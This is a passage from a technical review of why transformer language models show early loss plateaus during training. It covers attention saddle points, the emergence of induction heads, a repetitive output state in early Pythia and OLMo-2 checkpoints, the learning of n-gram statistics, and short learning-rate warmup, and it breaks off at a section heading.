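They repeated the comparison on six tasks. On a version of single-location regression, training the attention first gave a test loss of 0.43, while the output–attention–output order gave 0.01, the same as joint training. The exception was a task in which the string had to contain two target symbols. With a four-head network, training only the attention gave 94 per cent accuracy on this task, about the same as the output–attention–output order. Joint training reached 99 per cent.

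Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with several heads and random output weights, some heads may favour a target symbol by chance, so their attention gets a useful gradient immediately. If they are right, the delay should shrink as the number of heads grows. This could matter a lot in pretraining, since even the 70-million-parameter Pythia model has 48 heads. They do not say how many heads it would take.

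### From one attention layer to induction heads

An induction head needs two attention layers and output weights, so three sets of weights depend on each other. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed this case in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Each of their sequences contains $N$ item-label pairs followed by one of the items again, and the network has to predict that item's label. Items and labels are new random vectors in every sequence, so memorising pairs doesn't help.

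The network has two attention layers with one head each and a final linear layer. With 32-dimensional vectors, it has 28,672 parameters. Muşat and colleagues proved that if all the parameters start at zero, training can change them in only 19 independent ways, whatever the size of the network. The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all the items, or all the labels, leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the average gradient has no preferred direction. Each block of a weight matrix therefore stays zero, a multiple of the identity matrix, or a weighted sum of the identity and one other fixed matrix. The 19 coefficients in these expressions, called pseudo-parameters, describe the whole network.

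Only three of them became large in training, and together they form an induction head:

- $p$ makes each label attend to the item before it, as a previous-token head does.
- $m$ makes the final item attend to the label whose preceding item matches.
- $o$ turns the retrieved label into the output.

When Muşat and colleagues fixed the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed slightly sooner, so those 16 weren't helping.

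The three parameters always emerge in the order $o$, $m$, $p$. With uniform attention, the network's two layers return an average of everything in the context, which includes a little of the correct label. The output weight $o$ can therefore start learning from a signal proportional to $1/N$, which takes time proportional to $N$. The signal for $m$ is much weaker because the first layer only weakly retrieves each label's own item and the second layer spreads its attention over the whole context. Each effect contributes a factor of $1/N$, so $m$ needs time proportional to $N^2$. $p$ follows on the same timescale. Doubling the number of pairs therefore roughly quadruples the total wait.

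When $N$ is large and $o$ has settled near 1, the gradient formulas of Muşat and colleagues simplify to

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{e^{p}}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{m\,e^{p}}{2N^2}$$

These equations have the same form as those for $w$ and $\Delta a$, with $2N^2$ in place of $\sqrt{d}\,L$, so the same kind of feedback produces the plateau in both tasks. The quadratic exponent is close to the 2.25 that Zucchet and colleagues found in their recall experiments. They had already guessed that both attention layers contribute to it.

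The theory predicts that $p$ grows last, but in the language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, previous-token heads formed before induction heads. The theory could still hold for natural text, because $m$ is a weight that has almost no visible effect until $p$ grows. With 16 pairs, $m = 1$ and $p = 0$, the final item gives the correct label 3.2 per cent of its attention, compared with 3.1 per cent under uniform attention, so a score based on attention maps would miss the growth in $m$. In the same language model, K-composition was already growing thousands of steps before the previous-token heads formed, which is consistent with the theory. Natural text also gives previous-token heads another use, because common three-token sequences depend on the previous token, so these heads may form early without any help from the induction circuit.

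The evidence for the quadratic law is narrow. Muşat and colleagues measured emergence times only in the three-parameter system, with the answer always in the last pair. They also trained a more ordinary two-layer transformer on eight pairs. Its final weights nearly matched the predicted structure, but that result doesn't test the predicted timing.

### Several saddle points in a row

A language model must learn many attention patterns. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studies a task with three patterns. In the main experiment, the next token depends on the previous 12, which form three groups of four, and more recent groups have a stronger influence. A transformer with one layer and three heads could solve the task by assigning one group to each head.

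All three heads began by attending mainly to the most influential group. One then moved to the second group, and later another moved to the third. In one run, the first pattern was visible at training time 60, the second at 300 and the third at 1,000. Between these changes, the network's predictions came close to those of simpler transformers, first one that had access to only 4 tokens and then one that had access to 8.

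In a simplified version of the task, Yüksel and colleagues proved that attention heads that start identical all converge to the dominant pattern. This state is a saddle point, which one head can leave because of small differences between the heads. As it leaves, the value matrices of the other heads change, cancelling the errors it temporarily introduces. The researchers found the same cancellation in a trained transformer, which supports the theory more strongly than the staged loss curve alone.

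The stages depend on how much the patterns differ in importance. When all three groups had equal influence, one pattern formed first and the other two formed together. Smaller random initial attention weights slowed learning. When these weights started at zero, the heads stayed identical, so the network never got beyond the first pattern.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, found a different sequence of saddle points when they also let the token embeddings learn. They analysed a one-layer transformer on random sequences in which one token is much more common than the rest. Training goes through a repeating cycle:

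1. The embeddings and output weights grow along a single direction, while the query and key weights barely change. The network arrives at a saddle point where it predicts the next token purely from overall token frequencies.
2. At this saddle point, only the query and key weights can grow. They do so exponentially, and all tokens come to attend to the most frequent one. This is the focus phase.
3. The stronger attention changes the embeddings of common and rare tokens in opposite directions, which weakens the focus. This is the dilution phase.
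4. Small differences in frequency among the rare tokens open a new direction for the embeddings, and the cycle starts again with the next token.

In an experiment with four tokens, attention to the most frequent one rose between steps 350 and 550, then attention from the rarer tokens moved away from it. Chen and colleagues also trained the same architecture on WikiText (encyclopedia articles) and TinyStories (simple stories), and tracked six tokens in each corpus. In WikiText, for example, attention from the token "continue" moved to whitespace, then away from it, and ended up on "continue" itself. The results on natural text support the predicted movements of attention, but they don't show that each movement produces a plateau in the loss.

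### The role of small starting weights

Zucchet and colleagues' simplified layer can start at zero and still learn, because $w$ has a nonzero gradient there. In a standard transformer, queries and keys come from separate matrices that multiply each other. If both matrices are zero, their gradients are zero too, so they have to start from small random values. The size of those values affects the length of the plateau.

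The effect depends on how many small matrices are multiplied together. The first stage described by Chen and colleagues involves two, the embedding and output matrices. Their product grows exponentially, so making the starting weights ten times smaller adds a fixed amount to the wait. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) analyses a transformer in which three matrices, the value matrix and the two feedforward matrices, have to grow first. In its equations, the wait is inversely proportional to the size of the starting weights, so making them ten times smaller makes the wait ten times longer.

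With three or more small factors, the gradient and the curvature both vanish at zero. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) points out that descriptions based on curvature can miss such a saddle point. A linear approximation like the one used to derive the escape-time formula then cannot estimate the delay.

Chen and Luo prove that, in a one-layer network with two possible outputs, the query and key matrices stay almost unchanged until the other matrices have settled. The loss then reaches a plateau, after which the attention weights start to change. They observed the same order in a two-layer transformer trained on WikiText. This is some of the most direct evidence that attention lags behind on natural text, though the model was small and had no layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales hidden states.

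### What changes in a more realistic transformer

The derivation of the escape time assumes zero starting weights, attention that depends only on position, a single pattern to learn and gradient flow. Language models meet none of these conditions. Developers usually train them with Adam or a close variant, which adjusts each parameter's step size according to its recent gradients. A weak gradient therefore doesn't necessarily lead to small steps, which removes part of the reason for the plateau.

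Zucchet and colleagues relaxed several of these assumptions by training real transformers on the regression task. In most of the runs the relevant token was at a random position, and an extra input feature marked it. They fitted the length of the plateau as a power of $L$ times a power of $d$:

| Model and training | Exponent of $L$ | Exponent of $d$ | Effect of doubling $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified layer, gradient flow | 0.99 | 0.49 | 2.0 times as long |
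| One-layer transformer, stochastic gradient descent | 1.07 | 1.44 | 2.1 times |
| One-layer transformer, Adam | 0.57 | 1.31 | 1.5 times |
| Two-layer transformer with four heads, Adam | 0.80 | 1.29 | 1.7 times |
| Transformer, Adam, relevant token at a fixed position | 0.29 | 1.22 | 1.2 times |

Longer sequences and higher-dimensional tokens prolonged the plateau in every case, as the theory predicts, but by quite different amounts. Sequence length mattered much less with Adam, and less still when the relevant token was always in the same place. Dimension mattered much more in all the transformers than in the simplified layer. Adam was also faster overall, by a factor of almost 100 on the hardest versions of the task. The theory can therefore suggest which changes will lengthen a plateau, but its exponents don't hold even for a small transformer on the same task.

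Zucchet and colleagues found that network size had little effect on the length of the plateau, which grew with the number of layers to the power 0.06 and the number of heads to the power 0.16. The largest Pythia model has six times as many layers as the 70-million-parameter one and five times as many heads per layer, so its plateau would be about 1.4 times as long if the same exponents applied. The Pythia checkpoints around the induction bump are too far apart to show such a difference reliably, so the saddle account is compatible with the similar timing across model sizes.

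When more than one attention pattern must be learned, learning happens in stages, as Yüksel and colleagues observed with different optimizers and with or without layer normalisation. Their three patterns all serve one prediction rule, whereas in natural text the output weights can learn from thousands of other regularities while a given attention pattern is still missing. This might shorten the delay, because the output weights would already be informative, or lengthen it, because other gradients would dominate. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have not yet fully established the link between saddle points and the specialisation of attention heads in realistic transformers.

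## Do language models pass through the same repetitive state?

The saddle account makes claims about gradients and weights, which are hard to check in a large language model, but the outward signs of a plateau are easier to look for. Gopalani and Hu saw the same repetition state, with repeated tokens and nearly parallel hidden states, on synthetic tasks and in early checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2. It is less clear whether the state has the same cause in a language model or is related to the induction bump.

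### The repetition state on a synthetic task

The main task in the study is the moving-window sum, the task of adding neighbouring numbers modulo 17. Each sequence has 16 inputs between 1 and 16, then a separator, then 16 outputs, the first of which copies the first input. With four inputs instead of 16, a correct sequence would be:

`3 8 12 10 | 3 11 3 5`

On the plateau, a network might answer 3 7 7 7. It has learned to copy the first number, a partial solution, but gives much the same answer at every other position. Networks found partial solutions to other tasks too. Networks adding two four-digit numbers first learned the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1. Networks that had to rearrange a sequence first produced the right tokens in the wrong order.

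Gopalani and Hu measured repetition as the fraction of outputs that equal the next output:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{number of positions } i < n \text{ with } y_i = y_{i+1}}{n-1}$$

Correct answers to the moving-window sum have a $\rho$ of about 0.06 on average. The network's $\rho$ was low before training and reached about 0.8 within 50 steps. The hidden states changed in the same period. Their cosine similarity,

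$$\cos(h_i, h_j) = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert},$$

is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. Averaged over all pairs of output positions except those involving the first, it rose to about 0.95.

The attention progress measure is the share of attention on $\Omega$, the set of position pairs that matter for the task:

$$\mathrm{APM} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} |A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)} |A_{ij}|}$$

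The absolute values are there because Gopalani and Hu removed the softmax from their attention layer, so a weight $A_{ij}$ could be negative. Other researchers had suggested that the softmax causes abrupt learning by making gradients vanish. The plateau appeared without the softmax, though adding it back made the plateau longer.

Attention progress rose from near 0 to near 0.8, more gradually than accuracy did. The repetitive state began to fade before the loss dropped. Between steps 50 and 150, attention progress increased and repetition and similarity both declined, while the loss hardly fell.

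### Changing the attention

Hidden states at different positions stayed distinct before the attention layer, but their similarity approached 1 after it. This suggests that poor attention produces the repetitive state. Gopalani and Hu tested this by changing the attention during training.

Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by ten from the first step, which shortened the plateau, also limited the similarity to a brief peak of about 0.6. When the scaling began at step 25, 50 or 75 instead, the similarity dropped immediately and the repetition dropped soon after. Multiplying the attention by 0.2 or 0.5, which lengthened the plateau, also made the repetitive state last longer.

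They tracked the repetition state in their transplant experiment as well, in which the trained parts stayed fixed while the rest of the network learned from a random start:

| Trained parts held fixed | Loss plateau | Repetition state |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, query and key weights | Almost none | Weak; similarity peaks at about 0.45 |
| Embeddings and all attention weights | Almost none | Weaker; similarity peaks at about 0.15 |
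| Feedforward part | Remains | Remains |
| Embeddings and output layer | Remains | Remains |

Trained embeddings didn't help without trained attention, so the improvement in the first two rows comes from the attention weights. The difference between those two rows suggests that the attention layer's value and output weights also contribute to the similarity.

The prefix-sum task is a control for whether the network learns to repeat tokens by imitating its training data. Each output is the running total of the inputs, modulo 17. No input is a multiple of 17, so neighbouring outputs always differ and the training data contain no immediate repeats. The network still filled its answers with a few distinct tokens, and similarity reached 0.8.

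In the other control task, the correct answer is the first input repeated 16 times. A single gradient step raised the similarity to about 0.5, and the network soon gave the same token at more than 90 per cent of positions, even when that was wrong. The loss had no noticeable plateau. A network can therefore have parallel hidden states and repetitive output without being on a plateau, so finding both in a language model doesn't establish that it is on one.

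### Early checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2

Gopalani and Hu had Pythia models with 14 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters generate eight tokens after each of 100 school science questions from ARC-Easy. They then compared the last-layer hidden states that had produced those tokens. The average similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training, and it rose above 0.9 within a few training steps in all four models. Many of the outputs were a single token repeated, such as the newline.

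Repeated inputs probably don't explain the similarity between hidden states. Feeding a model the same token repeatedly would by itself make its hidden states similar, but the results were much the same when the models sampled tokens at random instead of always choosing the most probable one.

The earliest checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, from step 150, had a similarity of about 0.93. By the next checkpoint, at step 600, similarity had fallen to about 0.43, close to the values for untrained Pythia models, so by this measure the repetitive state had ended.

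Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found an early collapse with a different method. They ran 15,000 web texts through each checkpoint, took the hidden state at the last token of each text, and asked how many directions those states varied in. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the effective rank is

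$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

Effective rank measures how many directions variance is spread across, so variance spread evenly over 100 directions gives an effective rank of 100. In OLMo-2 and Pythia models, the effective rank fell quickly while the learning rate was still rising at the start of training. It then grew for a long time and later fell again. The training loss fell almost continuously throughout.

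This early collapse may not be the same event, because high cosine similarity alone doesn't imply a low effective rank. Effective rank is computed from the covariance, which describes variation around the average hidden state, while cosine similarity also reflects whatever all the states have in common. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of one shared vector of length 10 and a separate random vector of length 3, all at right angles. The average similarity is then 100/109, or about 0.92, even if the random vectors spread over every available direction and the effective rank is high.

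The proposed causes differ too. Li and colleagues reproduced the sequence of collapse, growth and renewed compression in a small linear model, but only when some tokens were much more common than others and the hidden states had fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens. If either condition was missing, the effective rank grew and then levelled off.

The moving-window sum meets neither condition. Its vocabulary has 18 tokens, far fewer than the network has hidden dimensions. Its outputs after the first are also almost equally common, with 0 correct 6.25 per cent of the time and each of the other 16 values 5.86 per cent. Li and colleagues' explanation for language models therefore can't account for the repetition state on this task. They also describe their findings as mainly correlational.

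### A model that knows only token frequencies

A simpler explanation for the repetition in the language models is that they have learned only how common each token is. Such a model makes the same prediction in every context, so if it always outputs its most probable token, it will repeat the most common token forever.

Language models do go through such a stage. For *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), Chang, Tu and Bergen trained five 124-million-parameter models and read their continuations of 100 text fragments. At step 100, 99.8 per cent of the output consisted of "the", commas and full stops. By step 1,000, the models were producing short common phrases, and 86.5 per cent of the continuations contained "of the first". Around this step, the models' predictions most closely matched the frequencies of single tokens. They later came closest to the frequencies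 of two-token sequences, then three-, four- and five-token ones. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) gives evidence of a similar progression in other kinds of model.

Frequency learning could also make hidden states parallel. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that a single direction in a model's output layer encodes token frequencies. They divide the final hidden state $y$ into a part along this direction and a part at right angles to it:

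$$y = \lambda\, d_{\text{prior}} + y_{\text{context}}$$

If $y_{\text{context}}$ were zero and $\lambda$ were 1, the model would predict roughly the token frequencies of its training corpus. In trained models, $\lambda$ is larger when the context gives little information. A model that hasn't learned to use context should therefore have hidden states that mostly point along $d_{\text{prior}}$, whatever the text.

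For OLMo-2, a similarity of 0.93 means that the context part is about a quarter as long as the shared part, if the context parts at different positions are all the same length and perpendicular to each other. At 0.43, the context part is slightly longer than the shared part. Both estimates also assume that the shared part lies along $d_{\text{prior}}$, which neither study checked at these checkpoints.

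One detail doesn't fit so neatly. In Pythia, similarity passes 0.9 within a few steps, but Liu and colleagues found that the model needs a few hundred steps to encode token frequencies well. The first few gradients may explain the difference. An untrained model gives each of its $|V|$ tokens about the same probability. If $p_v$ is the frequency of token $v$ and $w_v$ is its row in the output layer, the gradient with respect to the hidden states, averaged over the text, pushes them towards

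$$\sum_v \left(p_v - \frac{1}{|V|}\right) w_v.$$

This vector doesn't depend on the context, so every hidden state gets the same average push. This could make the states parallel long before the predicted frequencies are accurate.

Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, tried an intervention that could help test the frequency explanation. They observed that translation models output the corpus's token frequencies after a few hundred updates, so they initialized the output layer's bias to the logarithms of those frequencies. Translation quality rose earlier on five of six datasets, but they didn't measure the similarity of hidden states. If that similarity still rose above 0.9 in a language model initialized this way, the need to learn frequencies would not be enough to explain the rise.

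Some evidence of early copying is also compatible with the frequency explanation. *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (2023) reports that a language model early in training predicts a token already in its context at about 90 per cent of positions, and attributes this to a preference for copying. But a model that always predicts "the" would also score highly on this measure, because most texts contain "the" near the beginning.

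The frequency explanation also extends to the moving-window sum, despite its nearly equal frequencies. If a network can't use the inputs, a slight preference for one answer is enough to make it choose that answer at every position. In both the synthetic and natural cases, the network clearly isn't using the context yet. Interventions on the synthetic task show that slow attention learning is the reason. Gopalani and Hu observed the repetitive state in Pythia and OLMo-2 but didn't change the attention, so the same behavior there could simply reflect how little the models had learned about anything.

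### Does the state end before the induction bump?

If the repetition state were the language-model version of the plateau before induction heads, it should last until those heads start to form. The order is easier to compare in tokens than in training steps. A step is about 2.1 million tokens in Pythia and about 4.2 million in OLMo-2, judging by the token counts in its later checkpoint names.

| Model | What happens | Step | Tokens |
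|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters | Similarity passes 0.9 | First few | About 20 million or less |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | Similarity is 0.93 | 150 | 0.6 billion |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | Similarity is 0.43 | 600 | 2.5 billion |
| Pythia, 160 and 410 million | Previous-token head is partly formed | 512 | 1.1 billion |
| Pythia, 160 and 410 million | Previous-token head is almost fully formed | 1,000 | 2.1 billion |

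The last two rows come from *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Hengyu Li, 2026), which followed the attention heads of two Pythia models through 22 checkpoints each. Up to about 0.5 billion tokens, the heads behaved like those of an untrained model. In both models, the strongest previous-token head then put 37 per cent of its attention on the preceding token at step 512 and 95 per cent at step 1,000. Induction heads formed over the same period.

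The repetition state therefore starts far too early to be part of the induction bump, but its end is harder to place. In OLMo-2 it ended somewhere between 0.6 and 2.5 billion tokens, while the induction figures are for Pythia. Aoyama and colleagues found that batch size and context length determine when induction heads form, and OLMo-2 processes about twice as many tokens per step as Pythia. OLMo-2's induction heads may well have formed at a later token count than Pythia's, after the repetition state had ended. Some overlap is still possible, because there are only two early checkpoints.

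Repetitive output also continues after similarity falls. Li and colleagues print continuations from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 at step 1,000, well after similarity had fallen. Given a sentence about a ship sailing towards the horizon, the model wrote that the sky was "a dark, dark, dark" and kept repeating the word. Other continuations repeated whole phrases, such as "the first part of the 19th century". By step 10,000, or 330 million tokens, the 124-million-parameter models mostly wrote coherent sentences, but 10.8 per cent of their continuations still used some three-word phrase at least three times.

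These later loops may have a different cause. A model that has learned only token frequencies can't produce "the first part of the 19th century", let alone repeat it. It would need to have learned which words tend to follow each other. Once a phrase is in the context, an induction head would make the model more likely to write it again. Repetitive text at a checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the model is still in the repetition state.

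A language model can also leave the repetitive state without learning any attention pattern. In the moving-window sum, a network has to attend to the inputs to give different correct answers at different positions. In natural text, the current token alone provides a lot of information about the next one. To predict different tokens after "New" than after "of", a model needs different hidden states at those positions, and its embeddings and feedforward parts can produce that difference by themselves. The small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied spent its first 900 steps learning to predict from the current token, thousands of steps before its induction heads formed.

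A language model may leave the repetition state when it starts to learn which tokens follow which. This would fit the steady fall of the loss, because a model can learn token frequencies and common pairs before it forms induction heads. The long delay before induction heads form would come afterwards and need its own explanation.

### A later stage of copying

Pythia models go through another early stage that involves repetition, and here researchers did intervene on attention heads. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) gave the models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They counted how often a model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

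Accuracy started near 50 per cent, fell well below it and then rose to nearly 100 per cent. The lowest points were 32 per cent for the 160-million-parameter model and 29 per cent for the 410-million one, both at step 2,000 (4.2 billion tokens), and 36 per cent for the 1-billion one at step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens). Nine more runs of the 160-million-parameter model, with changes to the random seed, data order or starting weights, all had the same dip.

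The cause was a set of attention heads that copied the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with their averages on sentences without a repeated name, all three models moved towards the correct answer. To check that the heads were copying, Dahiya and Blondin changed the name that the heads read at its first mention and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. The heads' outputs then favoured the substituted name.

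The models recovered when another head learned to suppress the repeated name. In the 160-million-parameter model, this head gave the second "John" less than 1 per cent of its attention when performance was lowest and 85 per cent a thousand steps later. Putting the fully trained head into the early checkpoint raised accuracy from 32 to 69 per cent. It also moved the average difference between the two names' logits 35 per cent of the way to its value in the final model. In the two larger models, the same swap moved it 68 and 41 per cent of the way.

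This experiment resembles the transplants on the moving-window sum, where Gopalani and Hu continued training after the transplant and found that the network learned faster. Dahiya and Blondin didn't train the early checkpoint further, so they showed what the missing head would do there, but not whether it would have changed the course of training.

The copying stage also differs from the repetition state in how the model uses context. In the repetition state, a model produces much the same token whatever the context, whereas during the dip its preference depends on which name occurred twice. It is therefore already using the context, but with an incomplete rule. Copying a recent name is often a good guess in natural text, so it is a plausible partial solution to predicting names in general.

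The 160-million-parameter model's loss on a fixed sample of text fell from 3.73 to 3.14 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so the dip isn't a loss plateau either. The effect was also small in absolute terms. At the lowest point, the repeated name had an average probability of 2.4 per cent and the correct name 1.2 per cent, and on 98.67 per cent of prompts the model's most probable token was neither name.

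Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may be useless until there is some copying to correct, or the order may come from the training data. They suggest changing either the data or how copying develops during training, then measuring when suppression appears.

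## What else produces early plateaus in language model pretraining?

The copying stage in Pythia was a partial solution that hurt performance on one kind of sentence while the overall loss kept falling. On some synthetic tasks, the loss instead stays flat while the model relies on a partial solution, which may even prolong the plateau. A language model's loss can also flatten for reasons unrelated to any particular skill, such as the learning rate rising too quickly or worse predictions on some tokens offsetting gains on others. Researchers therefore have to rule out several other causes before attributing a plateau to slow attention learning.

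### Counting single tokens before pairs

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on Markov chains, in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Every sequence came from a new chain with its own random probabilities, so the network had to estimate them from the sequence itself. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the sequence so far is:

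`1 2 1 2 1 1 2 1`

Five of the eight tokens are 1, so a network that only counts tokens would predict another 1. But the current token is a 1, and three of the four earlier 1s led to a 2. If token $j$ has followed token $i$ a total of $c_{ij}$ times, $N_i$ is the number of tokens that have followed $i$, and there are $k$ possible tokens, the best estimate is

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}.$$

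This gives 2 a probability of 4/6, or 0.67. To count pairs this way, a transformer needs a previous-token head and a second head that attends to every token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. Together, these heads form a statistical version of the induction circuit.

A two-layer transformer without feedforward parts went through three stages. It started with uniform predictions, and its loss soon fell to the level given by single-token counts. The loss then improved only slightly for a long time before dropping again, close to the best possible value. The network's predictions were closest to single-token counting during the plateau and moved towards pair counting at the second drop. A one-layer transformer never made the second transition. When each token depended on the previous two, a network with three heads per layer went through four stages.

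Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain why training slows down at these intermediate solutions. If $p_\theta(x)$ is the network's prediction after sequence $x$ and $p(\cdot \mid x)$ is the true distribution of the next token, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\langle\, p_\theta(x) - p(\cdot \mid x),\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) \,\big\rangle.$$

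The left side of the brackets is the network's error, and the right side is how its prediction responds to a small change in the parameters. Suppose both the prediction and this response depend only on the last few tokens, and the prediction is the best possible given those tokens. The errors then average to zero over all contexts that share the same last few tokens, so the gradient is zero, even though a network that looked further back would do better.

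Varre and colleagues proved that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, solutions that count shorter runs of tokens get closer to meeting this condition as the input sequences get longer and the weights get larger. In an experiment where each token depended on the previous three, the test loss plateaued at levels that matched the losses of these simpler solutions.

This adds to the saddle account, because a network can also get stuck well after leaving its starting weights. In the simplified transformer, the second layer's value matrix and the output layer already have the values they need. So this kind of plateau doesn't require untrained output weights, which hold attention back in the regression task of Zucchet and colleagues. The proof doesn't establish how long training stays near each solution.

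### Does the simple solution delay the better one?

Edelman and colleagues also trained transformers on chains where single-token counts are useless, such as two-token chains in which the chance of switching tokens is the same from either one. These transformers learned to count pairs much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. This suggests that the simpler solution of counting single tokens delays learning to count pairs.

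A minimal model shows how it might do so. It has only a matrix for the second layer's matching and a list of weights for how far back the first layer attends, and both start out uniform. The first gradient step correctly moves the matrix towards matching identical tokens, but it moves the first layer towards the current token instead of the previous one. When the first layer attends to the current token and the second layer is still nearly uniform, the model counts single tokens. The first layer gets a useful signal only at the second step, because that signal depends on the second layer's progress. When single-token counts carry no information, the early pull towards the current token is much weaker.

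The analysis also predicts that the first layer temporarily favours tokens one, three or five places back, although only the token one place back is useful. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in the full transformer shortly before the second drop. But the minimal model spends little or no time at the single-token stage, so it doesn't reproduce the long plateau it is meant to explain.

Changing the chains also makes pair counts more useful. With two tokens, long sequences and switching probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, replacing single-token counts with pair counts lowers the ideal loss by about 0.08 nats on the original chains. The reduction is about 0.19 nats if the chance of switching is the same from both tokens. Some of the faster learning may come from a stronger signal for the right solution rather than from removing a distraction.

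### How close is the parallel in language models?

Language models also learn short patterns before longer ones, as Chang and colleagues found. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, James Michaelov, Roger Levy and Benjamin Bergen compared the predictions of more than 1,400 checkpoints with n-gram probabilities, which measure how often a word follows the previous *n* − 1 words in the training corpus. They found the same progression, from single words to five-word sequences.

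The researchers then tried to predict each model's output from three quantities: word frequency, five-word probability, and how similar a word's meaning is to that of its context. The influence of word frequency rose first, then declined while that of five-word probability grew, until both levelled off. When the influence of word frequency peaked, the three quantities together explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' predictions.

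This progression appeared in Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and in models trained on a different corpus. It also appeared in Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Michaelov and colleagues trained six Mamba models, six RWKV models and six transformers on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the three architectures correlated at 0.93 or higher.

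The order of learning is similar to that in the Markov task, but a language model can store the statistics in its weights. In the Markov task, every sequence has its own frequencies, so even single-token counts require the whole context. In natural text, "the" is common in nearly every document, so a model can learn its frequency and use it without the context. Liu and colleagues found that Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters encoded token frequencies in their output layers on almost the same schedule. To predict the second word of a common pair such as "New York", the model needs only the current token.

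The simple solution is also less likely to interfere with learning the more complex one in a language model. In the Markov task, the first layer has to switch from attending to the current token to attending to the previous one, so the two solutions compete for the same weights. A language model can keep its frequency information in the output layer while induction heads form elsewhere. It still uses the simple solution after training when the context gives little information.

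These phases also do not produce an obvious plateau in the loss. Dahiya and Blondin measured the loss of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, and it continued to fall after step 2,000, reaching 2.68 at step 10,000.

The closest counterpart to the Markov plateau is probably the delay before induction heads form, because these heads use statistics from the context. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier findings that they form only after a model has learned n-grams from its corpus. Learning this simpler solution first may delay the heads, but the order would be the same if corpus statistics were easier to learn or helped the heads form. A simple solution can also help, as it did when Meister and colleagues initialized translation models with token frequencies.

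### When the learning rate rises too quickly

The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually start with a very small rate and raise it to its peak over hundreds or thousands of steps, a period called warmup. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) cut warmup to 16 steps when training models of 93 and 170 million parameters on web text. At all five peak learning rates they tried, between about 0.0005 and 0.008, the loss fell quickly and then reached a plateau near the end of warmup. Higher peak rates caused larger spikes in the loss.

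They attribute this to sharpness, the curvature of the loss surface in its steepest direction. In one dimension, suppose that the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}s\theta^2$, where $s$ is the sharpness. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameter to

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta s)\,\theta.$$

If $\eta s = 1$, a single step reaches the minimum. If $\eta s = 1.9$, the step overshoots and lands on the other side, 90 per cent as far away, so the loss falls by only 19 per cent. At $\eta s = 2$ the parameter jumps back and forth without any improvement, and above 2 the loss grows. A network has many directions but only one learning rate, so the sharpest direction sets the limit:

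$$\eta < \frac{2}{s_{\max}}$$

For optimizers such as Adam, $s_{\max}$ has to take account of the separate scaling of each parameter.

Sharpness was very low before training, jumped after the first update, and then fell steeply. A normal warmup keeps the learning rate small until most of this fall is over, but a short one raises it while the loss surface is still sharp, and progress stalls. This also explains why the stall occurs only at the beginning of training.

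Several other experiments support this account. At the highest peak learning rate, shorter warmups made spikes more likely. The best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak rate over most of the range, although the two highest rates both worked best with 1,024 steps. The plateaus also appeared with Muon, a more stable optimizer, so a peculiarity of Adam can't fully explain them. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) similarly found noisy, unstable training when warmup was 1 to 5 per cent of a run, and noticeably smoother loss curves at 10 per cent.

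The mathematical argument is less complete than the experiments because it shows only that a step near the limit may bring almost no improvement. Zhou and colleagues also plotted sharpness without Adam's scaling, so their curves don't show directly that the learning rate had reached the limit that applies to Adam.

Short warmup probably matters little in well-tuned runs. The original OLMo models used 2,000 warmup steps at 1 billion parameters and 5,000 at 7 billion. Short warmup also can't explain the induction bump, because one-layer models trained on the same schedule didn't have one. It matters more when researchers shorten warmup to save compute in a small experiment and then mistake the resulting plateau for a stage of learning.

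### When improvements cancel out

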